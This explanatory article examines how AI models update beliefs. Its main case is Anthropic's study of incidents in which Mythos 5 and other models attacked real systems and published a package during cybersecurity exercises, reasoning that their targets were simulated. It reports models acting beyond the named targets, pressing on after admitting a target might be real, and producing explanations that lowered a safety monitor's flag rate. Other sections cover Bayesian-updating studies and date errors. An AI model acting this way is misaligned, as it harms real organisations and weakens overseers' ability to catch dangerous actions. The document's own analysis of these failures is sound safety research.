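An agent can't count both a sign and its absence as evidence of a simulation. If replies that come too fast are evidence of a simulation, replies at a normal speed must be at least slight evidence of a real connection. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tended to treat signs of reality as further evidence that its surroundings were simulated. A particular sign could be such evidence, but only if its absence would have made a simulation less likely.

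The models' high starting credence was more defensible, because the prompts had told them they had no internet access and many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. Anthropic suspects that such training may incline models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

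Even a justified 99% confidence that the target is simulated might not justify attacking it. If finding the flag is worth 1 unit and attacking a real company does 100 units of harm, attacking has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. In one follow-up test, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, though the question contained no new evidence about the target.

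### Anthropic's evidence of bias

Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 itself had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its steps. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% while it was testing its surroundings.

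This comparison doesn't prove bias by itself. The copies had not read the prompt saying they were in an exercise without internet access, so a perfect Bayesian in their position would also have been more likely to call the results real. But the prompt can't explain how Mythos 5's answers changed over time. The researchers interrupted replays of the record at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That fell to about 15% by step 250 and near zero when it published the package, around step 1,400, even though it had seen more evidence in the meantime that the internet was real.

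The researchers also edited the record to see what would change the agent's behaviour. When they strengthened the signs that the target was real just before the agent committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When they added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the agent never uploaded the package by the original route. A simulation could also display such a line, though its designers would have little reason to include it.

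Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had been biased toward reading evidence as justifying what they were doing. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and no single cause of the behavior in that model's training. Its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed less of this bias in tests. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the situation was simulated, which was true in these tests.

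Mythos 5's explanations also misled a program that Anthropic uses to look for dangerous behaviour. The program flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when the reasoning was removed. An overseer who accepts an agent's account of the evidence can therefore make the same mistake as the agent.

Opus 4.7's answers already described the target as real in 89% of cases, but in 75% they also stated that the model had permission. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against the target, which it did in 67% of replays with the record and 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. People who want to correct an agent with evidence therefore need to know which of its beliefs its action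 depends on.

### Experiments on changing a model's mind

Controlled experiments can compare a model's change of mind with the change Bayes' theorem requires. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it what a fictitious second model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. They showed Gemma its own first answer in half of the conditions and hid it in the other half. They measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

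Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. A model's own earlier answer adds no new information about a city's latitude, so a Bayesian would have changed its answer equally often in both cases. The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model.

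But Gemma also switched answers too easily. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved a Bayesian's, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. With two options, a Bayesian should switch only if its confidence in its first answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma usually switched at much higher confidence than that.

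| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian switches if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more than half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking because an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar mix of stubbornness and oversensitivity in GPT-4o. They suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential, but note that deference alone would not explain why opposing advice had so much more effect than supporting advice.

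Mythos 5 may have had a similar tendency to continue what it had started. The researchers inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and it stopped in 40% when three turns of its own activity came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this tendency contributed to the model's biased reading of the evidence. The two experiments are too different to show that the cause is the same.

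Other tests have found models giving up a belief too readily. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a model with a strong prior belief that read 25 facts supporting the belief and 25 contradicting it. If the facts are independent and equally strong, their likelihood ratios cancel out and a Bayesian's credence doesn't change. The model's credence dropped to 0.51, about where it would be if the model had started undecided. Combining its prior with the evidence by an explicit formula gave 0.74.

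A model can also form a reasonable belief and then fail to use it. In *BayesBench*, which tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from a series of observations, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next. Similarly, Mythos 5 wrote that a target might be real and continued anyway.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models updated their credences in closer agreement with the theorem. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, measures a model's probabilities before and after it sees evidence, then compares the later ones with what Bayes' rule derives from the earlier ones.

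Consistency would not have been enough in the incidents, though. Filbry and colleagues found that models could calculate updated probabilities almost exactly, but the prompt had supplied the likelihoods. Mythos 5 had to judge for itself how likely a simulation was to include a convincing copy of PyPI. If it had sincerely judged this certain, it could have stayed at 99% without misapplying Bayes' theorem.

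### The wrong year

Models have also explained away evidence about the date. In November 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the model rejected the claim and dismissed news articles, images and screenshots of search results as fabrications. Its search tool was switched off, so all the evidence came from Karpathy.

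If a model's training data ends in 2024, any articles about 2025 in it are forecasts, fiction or mistakes, so fabrication is a natural explanation for a new one. But people nearly always use a model after its training data ends, and a model that accounted for this would predict a current date later than that data. Fabrication is also less plausible when many sources agree, unless one person could have produced them all.

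An earlier model apologised for a similar mistake without correcting it. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the model had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. When the user asked what day it thought it was, the model said it had been completely wrong about the date, but then described April 2025 as about a year away, so it still took the year to be 2024.

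Old training data doesn't explain every such error. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT denied that it had happened. Columbia Journalism Review reports that some commentators blamed the model's training cutoff. The cutoff alone would have made ChatGPT's answers consistently out of date, but the Tow Center, a journalism research group, found that they were not.

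### Reading a credence from words and actions

All these studies infer a model's beliefs from its words, its actions or the probabilities of its outputs, and these can disagree. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the year a model takes to be the present in two ways. They asked it directly, and they had it continue phrases such as "In 2027 there" to see at which year it switched from "was" to "is" or "will". When a prompt stated a different year, the model's direct answer changed to that year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs did so in only 1.7%. Neither measure clearly shows what the model believes the date to be.

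In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first account of the attacks, reported that the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based only on what the models had written.

Anthropic's later evidence is still indirect. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when it was promised that operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into English produced descriptions suggesting that the internet was real at 44 of the 234 steps where the model explicitly called it simulated. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive.

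Actions are just as hard to interpret. An agent may attack because it is nearly sure that its target is simulated, or because it thinks the target may well be real but gives little weight to the harm. The experiment in which Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that the systems may be real, but acted the same way, fits the second explanation. It also fits the first, because an agent can write that something "may" be real while thinking this very unlikely.

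The models' mistaken beliefs in these cases were about their situation, not their objective, and correcting those beliefs did not necessarily change the objective. After the added line made clear that the internet was real, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated place to upload its package in 22% of replays. When the researchers gave the research model only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, it attacked none of the real targets but always began searching for simulated ones. However, when new instructions allowed it to give up without penalty if the exercise had broken down, in every replay it gave up on the flag within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.
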